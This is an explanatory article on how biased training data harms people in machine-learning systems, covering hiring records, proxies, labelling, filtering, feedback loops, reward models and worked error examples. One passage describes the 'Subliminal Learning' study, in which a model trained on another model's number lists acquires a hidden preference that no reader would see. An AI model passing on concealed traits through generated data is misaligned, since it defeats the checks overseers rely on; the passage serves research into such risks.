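# Biased training data in AI: how it causes harm, and whether engineers should refuse to use it

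## What is training-data bias?

Training-data bias occurs when the examples used to train a machine-learning system lead it to treat one group of people worse than others without good reason. The system takes its behaviour from these examples, which may be text, images, records or human ratings, instead of from rules written by a programmer. Bias matters most where a system helps to decide who gets a job, a loan or medical treatment. It also raises the question of what engineers should do when their employer intends to use data that they believe to be biased.

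A hypothetical company receives more applications than its recruiters can read, and it wants a model to pick out the applicants worth interviewing. It has records of 10,000 past applications, 7,000 from men and 3,000 from women. Its recruiters hired 700 of the men (10%) and 120 of the women (4%). The engineer who prepares the records notices the gap, but she cannot tell from the records alone whether it reflects the applicants' qualifications, the recruiters' prejudices or something else.

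Each past application is one example, made up of features and a label. The features are the recorded facts about the applicant (degree, previous employers, the words in the CV). The label is the answer the model learns to predict, here "hired" or "not hired". The model is a long formula with adjustable numbers. During training, a program runs the examples through the formula, compares each prediction with the label, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the mismatch. The engineer then applies the trained model to new applicants. The labels record what the recruiters decided, not who would do the job well, so the model learns to predict what the recruiters would have decided.

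A label of this kind is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something else. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) give the other examples of arrests as a proxy for crime and the painkillers a doctor prescribes as a proxy for the patient's pain. The company could replace "hired" with a label closer to what it wants, such as performance review scores, but only the people it hired have reviews. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) points out that an employer has no data on how the applicants it rejected would have performed, and that a model that learns from current staff is inherently skewed towards applicants who resemble them.

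Features can be proxies too. Sex is a protected characteristic, meaning that the law restricts unequal treatment based on it. In American employment law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and other statutes add age and disability. The engineer could delete the sex column, but other columns may carry much of the same information. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, a survey by Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2023), notes that names and spoken languages in a CV can correlate strongly with certain migration backgrounds, and that a model can use voice and appearance in a video interview as proxies for gender.

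Features can't be cleanly sorted into protected ones and harmless ones. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) use the example of lending to contrast race and gender with credit scores and income, which they treat as objective and relevant to the task. But some records of past repayment count only loans from formal banks, as Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) observe in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. Immigrant communities have historically borrowed more through informal channels, so these records understate how much debt they have repaid.

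Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn somewhat differently. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of web pages and books. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is whatever comes next in it. Developers then refine the model on much smaller and more specialised datasets. *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development* (Qian, Reif and Kahng, 2024) divides these into data for supervised fine-tuning, typically example answers to imitate, and data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, typically people's ratings of the model's outputs. If the hypothetical company bought access to a language model and asked it to rank CVs, the company's own hiring records might not be used in training, and the engineer would have no "hired" column to inspect. Any association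 between men and engineering jobs would come from the pretraining text or from the raters' idea of a good answer.

### Three meanings of "bias"

People who call the hiring records biased may be making different claims, and a manager can sincerely accept one while denying another.

People who call training data biased may mean that the records misrepresent the population. Mitchell and colleagues call this statistical bias, a systematic mismatch between the sample and the world as it currently is. A company would have this problem if it kept complete hiring records only from offices where few women applied. Lenders have it however carefully they keep records, because they can observe repayment only for people they lent to. Faulty measurement is another form of statistical bias. If police more readily arrest members of one group for the same conduct, arrest records overstate that group's share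 of crime.

Or they may mean that the records accurately describe an unjust world. Suppose the company's records are complete and correct, and its recruiters really did hire 120 women out of 3,000. If prejudice explains that figure, the records accurately show its effects. This is usually called societal or historical bias. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) distinguishes it from statistical bias using the example of redlining, the practice of denying mortgages and other housing services to neighbourhoods because of the race of the people who lived there. It treats the housing patterns that redlining produced as societal bias. Errors in recording where people live would be statistical bias.

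Calling an accurate record biased requires a view about how things ought to be. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as present when a variable relevant to the task depends on a sensitive characteristic although in principle it should not, and no statistic can settle whether it should. Suresh and Guttag give the example of image search. In 2018 women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and it is not obvious whether the results for "CEO" should match that figure. Google changed its results to show a higher share of women. Suresh and Guttag think that a range of stakeholders, including the people the results affect, should weigh the harm, and that their judgement may go against data that reflect reality perfectly.

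Finally, in popular usage, "bias" often means that a model's output is worse for a disadvantaged group, or puts its members at a disadvantage, without justification. This can happen without either of the other problems. A group that makes up 5% of the population will make up 5% of a representative sample, which may be too few examples for the model to learn the group's patterns well. A lopsided sample, meanwhile, does no harm when the imbalance is irrelevant to the task. Choices that engineers make after collecting the data can also cause unjustified disadvantages, so biased output does not by itself prove that the data caused it.

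These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. A colleague has a model that rates job candidates and seldom rates women as suitable. He also collects many more records of women, but his model doesn't improve, because the labels are human ratings and the new ratings have the same slant as the old ones. Likewise, at the hypothetical company, another 3,000 women's applications judged by the same recruiters would only let the model copy the recruiters more precisely. Suresh and Guttag therefore consider the phrase "biased data" too broad to guide a repair.

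### Biased for what use?

Whether a dataset puts anyone at an unjustified disadvantage depends on how people use it. The company could use the same 10,000 applications, unchanged, for three purposes. If its lawyers want to know whether recruiters treated women unfairly, the records are the best evidence they have, and "correcting" the hiring rates would destroy that evidence. The company could also use the records to forecast how many applications will arrive next spring. But if it uses them to choose whom to interview, it may apply the recruiters' old preferences to every new applicant.

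In *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets*, Ciston (2025) borrows the philosopher Sabina Leonelli's idea that information becomes data only in relation to its users and their aims. Where and when the data is used also matters. Suresh and Guttag note that data representative of Boston may not represent Indianapolis, or Boston thirty years later.

A dataset is biased for a stated use if it leads a model to treat some group systematically and unjustifiably worse. Engineers can check a claim of bias only if it names the use. They can then test whether, for example, the model treats women worse than men. They may still disagree about whether the difference is unjustified, partly because reasonable measures of fairness can conflict.

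One basic way to test a model for bias is to measure its subgroup error rate, which is how often it is wrong for one group. Suppose an engineer tries the model on 800 men and 200 women whose suitability as applicants she has established independently. The model misjudges 64 men and 36 women. Its overall error rate is 10%, but it is wrong about 8% of the men and 18% of the women.

She needed an independent means of checking the model. If she had used the recruiters' past decisions instead, a model that reproduced them exactly would have had an error rate of zero for both sexes, however unfair the decisions were.

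The women in this example lose a chance at a job. Researchers call this an allocative harm, which occurs when a system's output deprives someone of a job, a loan, treatment or some other good. A representational harm occurs when the output demeans, stereotypes or erases a group, whether or not anyone loses anything tangible. The same system can cause both. Suresh and Guttag cite a search engine that disproportionately showed advertisements about criminal records when users searched for African American names. The stereotype does representational harm even if no lender sees the advertisements, and if a lender saw them and turned an applicant down, that would be an allocative harm. The harm from a biased hiring model is mostly allocative. A language model that drafts the company's job advertisements and always writes "he" for the engineer does representational harm, and it may also do allocative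 harm if women stop applying.

### Who chooses the data

The engineer who trains a model often did not choose the dataset. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021), an interview study covering 28 organisations, found that in most of them the team that builds the model does not collect or own the data, and often does not understand the data well. Sometimes the product team, which is responsible for the software around the model, provides the data and holds most of the bargaining power. One model builder received a spreadsheet with 50 rows. Teams that download public datasets have almost no say over what is in them. Teams that rely on another department of their own company usually have little bargaining power either, and use whatever data they can get. Only the teams that hired an outside firm to collect or label data could set their own expectations, and even they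 ran into trouble when their instructions were vague.

In hiring, the company that builds the model often has only partial control over the label, the outcome the model is trained to predict. Raghavan and colleagues examined the websites of 18 vendors of algorithmic hiring assessments in April 2019. Eight built assessments from data on the client's past and current employees, and vendors generally let the client choose the outcome, such as sales figures, performance reviews or how long people stay. The market has changed since, and the websites show only what vendors chose to disclose. Still, this arrangement divides responsibility awkwardly, because the client chooses the label but the vendor's engineers are the ones in a position to see what is wrong with it.

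The choice of label may not look like a choice about data. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) draws on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team to describe how a varied group of people turns a business goal into something a model can predict. If such a group chooses "hired" as the label, that choice may cause much of the harm.

Responsibility for training data is more spread out with language models. Qian and colleagues list deciding whether to train on a dataset among the tasks of people at Google who work with such data, including software developers, research scientists, product managers and product counsel. Some engineers therefore make that decision or share in it. Yet the ten practitioners they interviewed mostly judged data by reading a handful of examples in a spreadsheet. One who worked on model refinement said his side assumes the data team has fixed everything,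 unless the trained model looks wrong. Another said that different teams contribute many subsets of data and that "nobody really reviews it because you can't". The sample is small and comes from a single company, but that company is one of the leading developers.

Managers influence fairness work even where engineers make the technical choices. In *Collaboration Challenges*, only two interviewees from model teams reported receiving any requirement about fairness. That finding is now partly out of date, because *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, found that companies have set up more regular fairness testing since about 2023. But more than 120 of those studies still reported that companies often rank such work below the rest of AI development, and many described leaders pushing back when it costs money or delays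 a launch. Leaders' support appears to make a large difference. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, leadership commitment was associated with 1.94 to 4.42 times the baseline likelihood of taking each responsible-AI measure, though companies with committed leaders may differ in other ways too.

What an engineer can refuse therefore depends on who controls the data. If her own company holds the hiring records, she can decline to train on them and propose another label to a manager. At a vendor, she would be turning down a client's data, and perhaps the client. If her employer builds on a pretrained model, another company chose the data and finished training before she arrived. Deng and colleagues note that outsiders can often see little of what went into such models. Since she cannot keep those data out of the model, she can only object to using it for hiring.

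## How does bias get into a training set?

Bias can enter a training set at every step of building it. Someone decides which people or web pages to include and what to record about them. Annotators label the data, and a program deletes unwanted material. Once a model is in use, its decisions affect the data collected for the next training set.

Suresh and Guttag (2021) give a widely used account of these steps in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, a revised version of the paper with the smile-detector example. They list seven sources of harm, three of which concern the data. Historical bias is injustice that the data accurately records. Representation bias comes from who is in the sample, and measurement bias comes from the proxies the team chooses as features and labels.

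The other four arise after the dataset exists. Aggregation bias occurs when engineers fit one model to groups that need different ones. Learning bias occurs when a choice made in training, such as shrinking the model to save memory, reduces accuracy more on rare cases than on common ones. Evaluation bias comes from unrepresentative test data. For example, some face benchmarks had too few pictures of dark-skinned women to reveal the failures that the *Gender Shades* study exposed. Deployment bias occurs when people use a model for a purpose it wasn't built for, which repairing the training data can't prevent. For instance, judges might set the length of a sentence with a tool meant to predict reoffending.

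### The world the data describe

The best-known example of historical bias is a recruiting tool that Amazon began building in 2014. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) cites five people familiar with the project. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job and location, to rate applicants from one to five stars. It trained them on ten years of CVs sent to the company, most of them from men, and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms.

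By 2015 Amazon had realised that its models' ratings of candidates for technical jobs were gender-biased. The models marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to treat these terms neutrally, but could not be sure that the models would not separate men from women in other ways. It had disbanded the team by early 2017.

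This case supports a narrower conclusion than the one people often draw from it, that mostly male data produce a sexist model. If recruiters had hired the women in the pool at the same rate as the men, the word "women's" would not have helped a model predict who got hired. Either the outcomes differed, or the models rewarded applicants for resembling the typical past applicant. Dastin does not report which outcome the models learned to predict. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they looked at the recommendations.

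### Who is easy to collect

Datasets overrepresent people who are easy to reach. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures that researchers long used to train and compare image-recognition systems, was supposed to cover natural images in general, but about 45% of its pictures came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. Suresh and Guttag cite a 2017 test in which a model trained on ImageNet was significantly worse at recognising categories such as "bridegroom" in pictures from Pakistan or India.

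Text has the same problem, because people who write little online, or write in languages with few web pages, contribute little to the pretraining data. By OpenAI's count, about 93% of the words in the training data of GPT-3, its 2020 language model, were English. Researchers call languages with little digital text "low-resource", but some of these languages have tens of millions of speakers.

Even within English, a language model's accuracy can depend on dialect. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) tested models on the same reasoning problems in standard American English and in African American English. Every model family tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did worse in African American English. In nine smaller open models, the change of dialect lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while adding typing errors to the standard text lowered it by at most 1.2.

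Scarce training text is the obvious explanation for the accuracy gap, but the study could not confirm this because it trained no models. It did find some evidence against another possible cause, the tokenizer, which is the program that cuts text into fragments before a model reads it. Tokenizers split African American English into more pieces, but the gap did not consistently shrink when Elle made the models read character by character.

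### What the team records

A proxy such as arrests can reflect the same behaviour differently in different groups. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each contain 100 who commit an offence, and the police arrest 40 of them in the first group and 20 in the second. A model trained on arrests will learn to rate the first group as twice as risky.

Suresh and Guttag give the example of COMPAS, a tool that some American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It used rearrest as a proxy for reoffending, although police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS was more likely to have rated Black defendants as high-risk. The proxy may well have contributed to that gap, but it is hard to say how much, because ProPublica also had to judge who had reoffended from police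 records, which leave out undetected crime.

The same fault appears wherever institutions watch or treat groups differently. A factory that inspects one site more strictly will record more errors there. Diagnoses are a poor proxy for a disease that doctors miss more often in women. One widely used American health algorithm measured illness by the cost of a patient's care, which is a poor proxy if some patients get less care for the same condition.

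### Who attaches the labels

Suresh and Guttag count annotators' prejudices as measurement bias, but labelling deserves separate treatment because the team controls it. Most of the research on biased labelling concerns toxicity, meaning whether a post is abusive or offensive. Platforms train models on toxicity labels to decide which posts to remove.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two sets of tweets, one of 25,000 and one of 100,000, that paid online workers had labelled. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. Tweets that looked like African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the first set (a correlation of 0.42, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) and "abusive" in the second (0.35).

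They then trained a model on each set. Among tweets that annotators had considered harmless, the first model wrongly flagged 46% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. But its overall accuracy was higher for African American English (94% compared with 88%), presumably because annotators had labelled most of those tweets offensive. An engineer who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the model worked better for Black users.

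The tweets might have differed in content as well as dialect, so these figures alone can't show that the labels were wrong. To test this, Sap and colleagues ran an experiment on 1,351 tweets. When they told annotators each tweet's likely dialect, the share of African American English tweets that annotators thought would offend someone fell from 42.5% to 33.1%. The text was identical, so the drop must come from how annotators read it. Still, three quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced.

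*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) later confirmed the pattern across a wider range of datasets. Models trained on each of the five flagged African American English more often. According to a review, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a 2022 follow-up measured annotators' attitudes and found that those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic.

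If members of the group a post concerns replaced outsiders as annotators, a filter would become stricter for some groups and looser for others. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had three members of the targeted group and three outsiders rate each of 6,822 posts, and the two sides disagreed on 27.5% of them. Outsiders more often saw harm that members did not, particularly in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people, but in posts about Asian people they more often missed harm that members saw.

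Researchers still disagree about how much an annotator's identity affects the labels. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found that the biases linked to identity were mild or moderate in most cases. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs that communities have reclaimed, argues that comparing members with outsiders hides disagreement within each community. If so, a team cannot fix its labels by hiring one or two people to speak for a group.

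### What the filter deletes

Web text contains spam, pornography and abuse, so developers filter it before training. In 2019 Google researchers built C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages, to train a language model called T5. Their program discarded every page that contained any word on a public list of obscene terms.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reconstructed what this blocklist removed. The blocklist deleted 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against about 6% of those in white-aligned English. It was also unusually likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people, although many of those pages were neither sexual nor offensive. In a sample of the removed pages, only about a third were mainly sexual.

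*The social construction of datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2024) draws on interviews with 18 people who built well-known datasets, including one of C4's creators. The creator said the team left the list unedited because changing it would have meant "putting our own beliefs about what is and isn't bad" into the data. But using the list unedited put its compilers' beliefs into the data instead. The creator thought at the time that the filter probably did the model no harm, because the standard tests rarely mention sex, but later called it "boneheaded".

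Deleted pages are particularly hard to notice because an engineer who inspects the finished dataset never sees them. Many developers have since replaced word lists with models that score each page for quality, but these also introduce bias. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) tested a filter of the kind used for GPT-3 on American school newspapers and found that it favoured newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas.

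### When a model's decisions become data

Some police forces use software that predicts where crime will happen. Officers patrol those places and record the crimes they find there, and those records become training data for the software's next forecast.

In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated predictive policing in Oakland, California, using police drug-crime records and the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold predictive policing software. They estimated from a national survey that drug users lived all over the city, but the police records were concentrated in a few poorer and mostly non-white neighbourhoods. The algorithm would have sent officers back to those neighbourhoods, subjecting Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents.

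New data might seem likely to correct the error in time. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, showed mathematically why they need not. In a simplified version of their model, a city has two districts, A and B, and one patrol a day. The patrol goes to A with probability *p*, which is A's share of all crimes recorded so far. It finds a crime with probability *a* if it goes to A and *b* if it goes to B. A's expected share of new records is then

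*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If crime is equally common in both districts, *a* equals *b* and the formula reduces to *p*. Suppose A starts with 60% of the records only because police used to patrol it more. A will also supply 60% of new records on average, even though half the crime is in B. If crime is slightly more common in A, A's expected share of new records always exceeds its current share, and eventually almost every patrol goes there. Reports from residents weaken this feedback loop because they don't depend on where the patrol went. Police can also correct for the loop by giving less weight to crimes found in places they visit often.

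Both papers describe models. A field trial produced less alarming results. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler, 2018) compared days when Los Angeles officers followed PredPol's forecasts with days when they followed human analysts' forecasts. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly. Two of the three researchers had co-founded PredPol. The comparison also doesn't show whether the human analysts' patrols were already skewed. If they were, the software may have matched an existing bias.

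Hiring can produce a similar loop if a company retrains its model only on applicants whom the model itself recommended.

### Human ratings and machine-written text

Bias can also enter language models and image generators through people's ratings of their outputs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two outputs people prefer, and then adjust the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The raters' tastes can therefore affect what every user sees.

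*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu et al., 2025) traced a gender bias from people's ratings of pictures into video generators. In one widely used set of ratings, people chose between two pictures for the same caption. When one picture showed a man and the other a woman, raters tended to prefer the man for 18 of 26 activities. A reward model trained on those ratings scored pictures of men higher. The video generator already depicted "a person" as a man about 90% of the time, and tuning it with this reward model raised the share to about 96%. Tuning with a second reward model, trained on ratings that leaned towards women, cut the share to about 69%.

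Cai and colleagues then built two sets of ratings from the same pictures, one always favoring the man and the other always favoring the woman. The share of men in the generator's output rose to about 98% with the first set and fell to about 65% with the second. Since only the preferences differed, they must have caused the difference.

In text, the effects are subtler. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) showed a reward model the same answer to pairs of prompts that differed only in race or sex. The reward model scored the answer higher when the prompt indicated a white or male person. A constant bonus of this kind has no effect on GRPO, a common training method, because GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. But the paper also found that the reward model gave higher scores to answers written for the particular version of the prompt. This preference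 does affect GRPO, and it encourages the language model to answer people differently according to their race or sex.

The direction of bias in reward models varies. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. But in *The Dialect Tax*, where ten reward models scored the same problems and answers in two dialects, the preferred dialect depended on the type of task, and the effects were small. Reward models are usually built on pretrained language models, so raters are not the only source of bias. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some of it to pretraining.

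The other new source is text written by models. Developers use it because it is cheap, and they also collect some by accident when they gather web pages. Even *ModelCitizens*, a dataset meant to represent communities better, uses posts from an earlier collection of machine-written statements and surrounding conversations written by GPT-4o.

A model trained on another model's output can pick up habits that no reader would notice in the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on those lists, and it named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different base models. The experiment did not test racial or sexual prejudice, but it suggests that checking generated data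 for offensive content is not enough to keep bias out.

Generated text may also make rare patterns less frequent in a training set. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and found that uncommon patterns disappeared first. Minority dialects and unusual life histories are uncommon in most datasets. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that models did not collapse if developers added generated text to the original human data instead of replacing it.

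### Why dataset creators take shortcuts

The people who build datasets often know about these problems. Those interviewed for *Building Better Datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2024) described shortages of time, money and staff, and pressure to produce something large. One of the teams interviewed filmed people assembling IKEA furniture so that models could learn to recognise human movement. It recruited mostly from its own computer science department, and only a quarter of the participants were women. The team had wanted a better balance, but was short of time and money and did not want to discard recordings it had already made. An existing program for tracking body positions then did worse on the women in the recordings. The team suspected that the program's own training data lacked variety in clothing, including headscarves, which would mean that gaps in one dataset had caused errors in another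 team's work.

Larger datasets are harder to check. A creator of C4 said that at some point a dataset becomes too large to audit, especially by hand. Some interviewees hoped that the volume of data would outweigh bad material. That can work for random errors, but a blocklist that deletes text in one dialect more often than text in another will do so at any scale.

Academic incentives also discourage care. A creator of TweetEval, a set of language tests assembled from existing datasets, said the team did not check for bias because most of the components had already been published. Another interviewee said that reviewers copy a paper's stated limitations into their reasons for rejecting it, which gives creators a motive to leave them out. A team can also have no one responsible for the dataset. One of the nine people who worked on T5 said that "none of us was the dataset person".

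Orr and Crawford held these interviews in 2022, mostly with university researchers. Private-sector employees were reluctant to take part, so the interviews provide little evidence about whether large companies, which have more money for data work, take fewer shortcuts.

| Source of bias | Example | Sign an engineer could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | Amazon's recruiting tool | Past human decisions supplied the labels, and success rates differ between groups |
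| Representation | ImageNet's shortage of pictures from India and China | A group's share of the data is far below its share of the people the model will serve |
| Measurement | Rearrest as a proxy for reoffending | Institutions test, inspect or police one group more than another |
| Labelling | Tweets in African American English | Labels change when annotators learn the context, or when different people do the labelling |
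| Filtering | C4's blocklist | The filter removes some dialects or topics at much higher rates |
| Feedback | Predictive policing | New records come mainly from places or people the model selected |
| Preference ratings | Video generators that favour men | Scores change when only the race or sex of the person changes |
| Machine-written text | The model that learned to prefer owls | Nobody recorded which model wrote the text, or rare topics and dialects are scarcer than in human writing |

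## How does biased data produce a worse result for one person?

Training usually minimises a model's average error over all the examples. Each group affects that average in proportion to its share of the data, so a model can be wrong about many members of a small group and still have a low overall error rate. A model can also produce worse results for people because of details that tend to go with their sex, race or first language, even if engineers have removed those characteristics from the data.

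### Minimising average error

Suppose a company gives applicants a test with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. It wants a model to choose a single cut-off score, and it will interview everyone who scores above it. It has records of 1,000 past applicants, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. Members of A can do the job if they score above 50. Members of B can do it if they score above 40, perhaps because they took the test in their second language. The records are representative, and the labels correctly show who could do the job.

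The cut-off with the lowest error is 50. Its only mistakes are rejecting ten qualified members of B who score between 40 and 50, so the overall error is 1%. But only 60 members of B are qualified, so the model rejects one in six of them, including a woman who scores 45. Lowering the cut-off by one point would give an interview to one more qualified member of B, but also to nine unqualified members of A.

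More data of the same kind would not help her. With 10,000 applicants in the same proportions, the one-point change would admit 10 qualified members of B and 90 unqualified members of A, and the best cut-off would still be 50.

Balancing the data does not fix the problem either. With 500 applicants from each group, moving the cut-off by one point corrects five mistakes and makes five new ones. Every cut-off from 40 to 50 gives the same overall error of 5%, so training to minimize that error can still produce one that rejects the woman who scores 45.

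| Applicants | Cut-off | Unqualified members of A accepted | Qualified members of B rejected | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 A, 100 B | 50 | 0 | 10 | 1% |
| 900 A, 100 B | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5% |
| 900 A, 100 B | 40 | 90 | 0 | 9% |
| 500 A, 500 B | 50 | 0 | 50 | 5% |
| 500 A, 500 B | 45 | 25 | 25 | 5% |
| 500 A, 500 B | 40 | 50 | 0 | 5% |

One cut-off cannot fit two groups for whom the same score means different things. Suresh and Guttag call this aggregation bias. A model that also used each applicant's group could set the cut-off at 50 for A and 40 for B and make no mistakes, though the law may forbid an employer to do that.

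Models with millions of adjustable numbers are far more flexible than a cut-off, but training usually weights the groups in the same way. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, set out the arithmetic for models that mark school tests. If *n*₁ of the *n* training examples come from pupils who are still learning English and *n*₂ come from everyone else, the program minimises

(*n*₁/*n*) × *R*₁ + (*n*₂/*n*) × *R*₂,

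where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the average errors on the two groups. The adjustments that the program makes to the model follow the same proportions. In the Californian science test they studied, English learners wrote about 14% of the answers. Answers by English learners that earned the top mark were less than 1% of the total, so a model could mark every one of them down and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

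A group's share of the training data can also fall over time if the model serves it badly. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) simulated a service with two groups of 1,000 users, who were more likely to leave if the model made mistakes about them. At first the model was about equally accurate for both groups. Then chance left one group with slightly fewer users, so the next round of training gave it slightly less weight, and it lost more users. After 500 rounds, that group had almost vanished from the data and had a high error rate. Real users have other reasons to stay or leave, but the simulation shows that equal numbers at the start do not guarantee equal treatment later.

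### Proxies for a deleted characteristic

A model can still rely on a protected characteristic after it has been deleted from the data. At the hypothetical company with 10,000 past applications, recruiters hired 10% of 7,000 men and 4% of 3,000 women. The engineer deletes the sex column, but 40% of the women's CVs and 2% of the men's mention netball. The recruiters paid no attention to netball when they made their decisions.

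Netball then appears on the CVs of 1,200 women and 140 men. The recruiters hired 62 of these 1,340 people, or 4.6%, and 758 of the other 8,660 applicants, or 8.8%. Netball therefore helps to predict who was hired, and a model trained on these records will tend to give lower scores to CVs that mention it, even though nobody programmed in a link between netball and sex. A man who mentions netball will lose marks too, while a woman who leaves it out will avoid this particular penalty.

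A single word in a CV is a crude clue to the applicant's group, but a model can combine hundreds of them, as Amazon's recruiting tool did. Writing style can also reveal group membership. Wang and colleagues compared answers that had earned the same mark and found that a simple classifier, given one answer from an English learner and one from another student, could pick out the English learner's answer about 80% of the time.

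The same thing can happen with medical images. If most of the sick people in a training set are men, a model can lower its error by detecting signs of maleness instead of signs of disease. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* tested this with photoacoustic tomography, which makes images of the body using light and ultrasound. The training sets ranged from one in which the disease was equally common in men and women to one in which every sick person was male. The models used sex as a shortcut, which can lead them to miss disease in women.

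Proxies do not always harm the smaller group. In the cut-off example, a detail that identified members of B would let a more flexible model interpret their scores correctly, and deleting it would bring back the mistakes. The netball proxy does harm because the labels record recruiters' decisions, which differed by sex. To decide whether to delete a column, an engineer therefore needs to know what the labels measure as well as how strongly the column correlates with a protected characteristic.

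### How a model can exaggerate a skew

A model's predictions can be more lopsided than its training data. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) gave an early and widely cited demonstration using imSitu, a collection of pictures labelled with an activity and the person doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training pictures of cooking, but when the trained model labelled new pictures, it identified the cook as a man only 16% of the time.

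When a picture is unclear, a model makes fewer errors by predicting the more likely answer. Suppose that 67 of 100 cooks are women, and that the cook is clearly visible in only half the pictures. If the model always predicts "woman" for the unclear half, it will be right 67% of the time. If it predicted "woman" for a random 67% of those pictures and "man" for the rest, it would be right only about 56% of the time. But always predicting "woman" leaves men as only about 16 or 17% of the predicted cooks. The figure of one half is hypothetical, since Zhao and colleagues did not measure how many pictures were unclear. Still, the example shows how a model can halve men's share of the cooks while making the best available prediction for each picture.

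The skew grew much more for cooking than for the average activity. Across the 212 activities in imSitu, it grew by 5 percentage points on average, and by 7.2 points for activities that were already heavily skewed towards one sex. The model exaggerated the skew in fewer than half of these activities. In MS-COCO, another set of pictures, the average increase was 3.6 points.

These image models are now very old, but amplification still occurs. Wang and colleagues trained a language model called BERT on human-marked answers to five science questions. They used only about 1,400 answers per question to imitate a shortage of data. On every question, English learners were further behind in top marks when the model did the marking than when humans did. The gap was 3.4% to 9.0% larger. BERT dates from 2018 and is tiny by current standards, so these figures are weak evidence of how a frontier model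 would mark the same answers. The study also treated the human marks as correct, so it could not detect any unfairness in them.

When marking pupils' answers, the model may amplify bias by giving undeserved top marks more often to fluent English speakers and by withholding deserved ones more often from English learners. The second error takes a mark from a pupil who gave a good answer, and an average score for the whole school would not reveal it.

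A 2022 study by Hall and colleagues, cited in *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), found that image classifiers amplify bias mainly when a person's group is easier to recognise than whatever the model is supposed to predict. Amplification also varied with the model's capacity and overconfidence. These findings come from controlled settings and may not apply to language models, which go through several stages of training, each of which could increase, preserve or reduce a bias.

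### Names and dialects in a conversation

A language model predicts each word of its answer from everything in the conversation so far, including the user's name and the way she writes. Suppose a certain first name appears in the pretraining text mostly alongside words about low-paid work. If a user with that name asks for career advice, the association can make those words slightly more likely in the answer. Each word affects the ones after it, so a small difference in the first sentence can lead to quite different advice. The user sees only her own answer, so she can't easily tell what someone with another name would have got.

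Dialect can affect an answer in two ways. If the pretraining text contains little of a dialect, the model may interpret it less accurately, because errors on that dialect add little to the average error. This may explain the accuracy gap that Elle found for African American English. Alternatively, the model may interpret the dialect accurately but have learned to associate it with poverty or crime. More text in the dialect might help with the first problem, but it would not remove the association if the new text contained it too.

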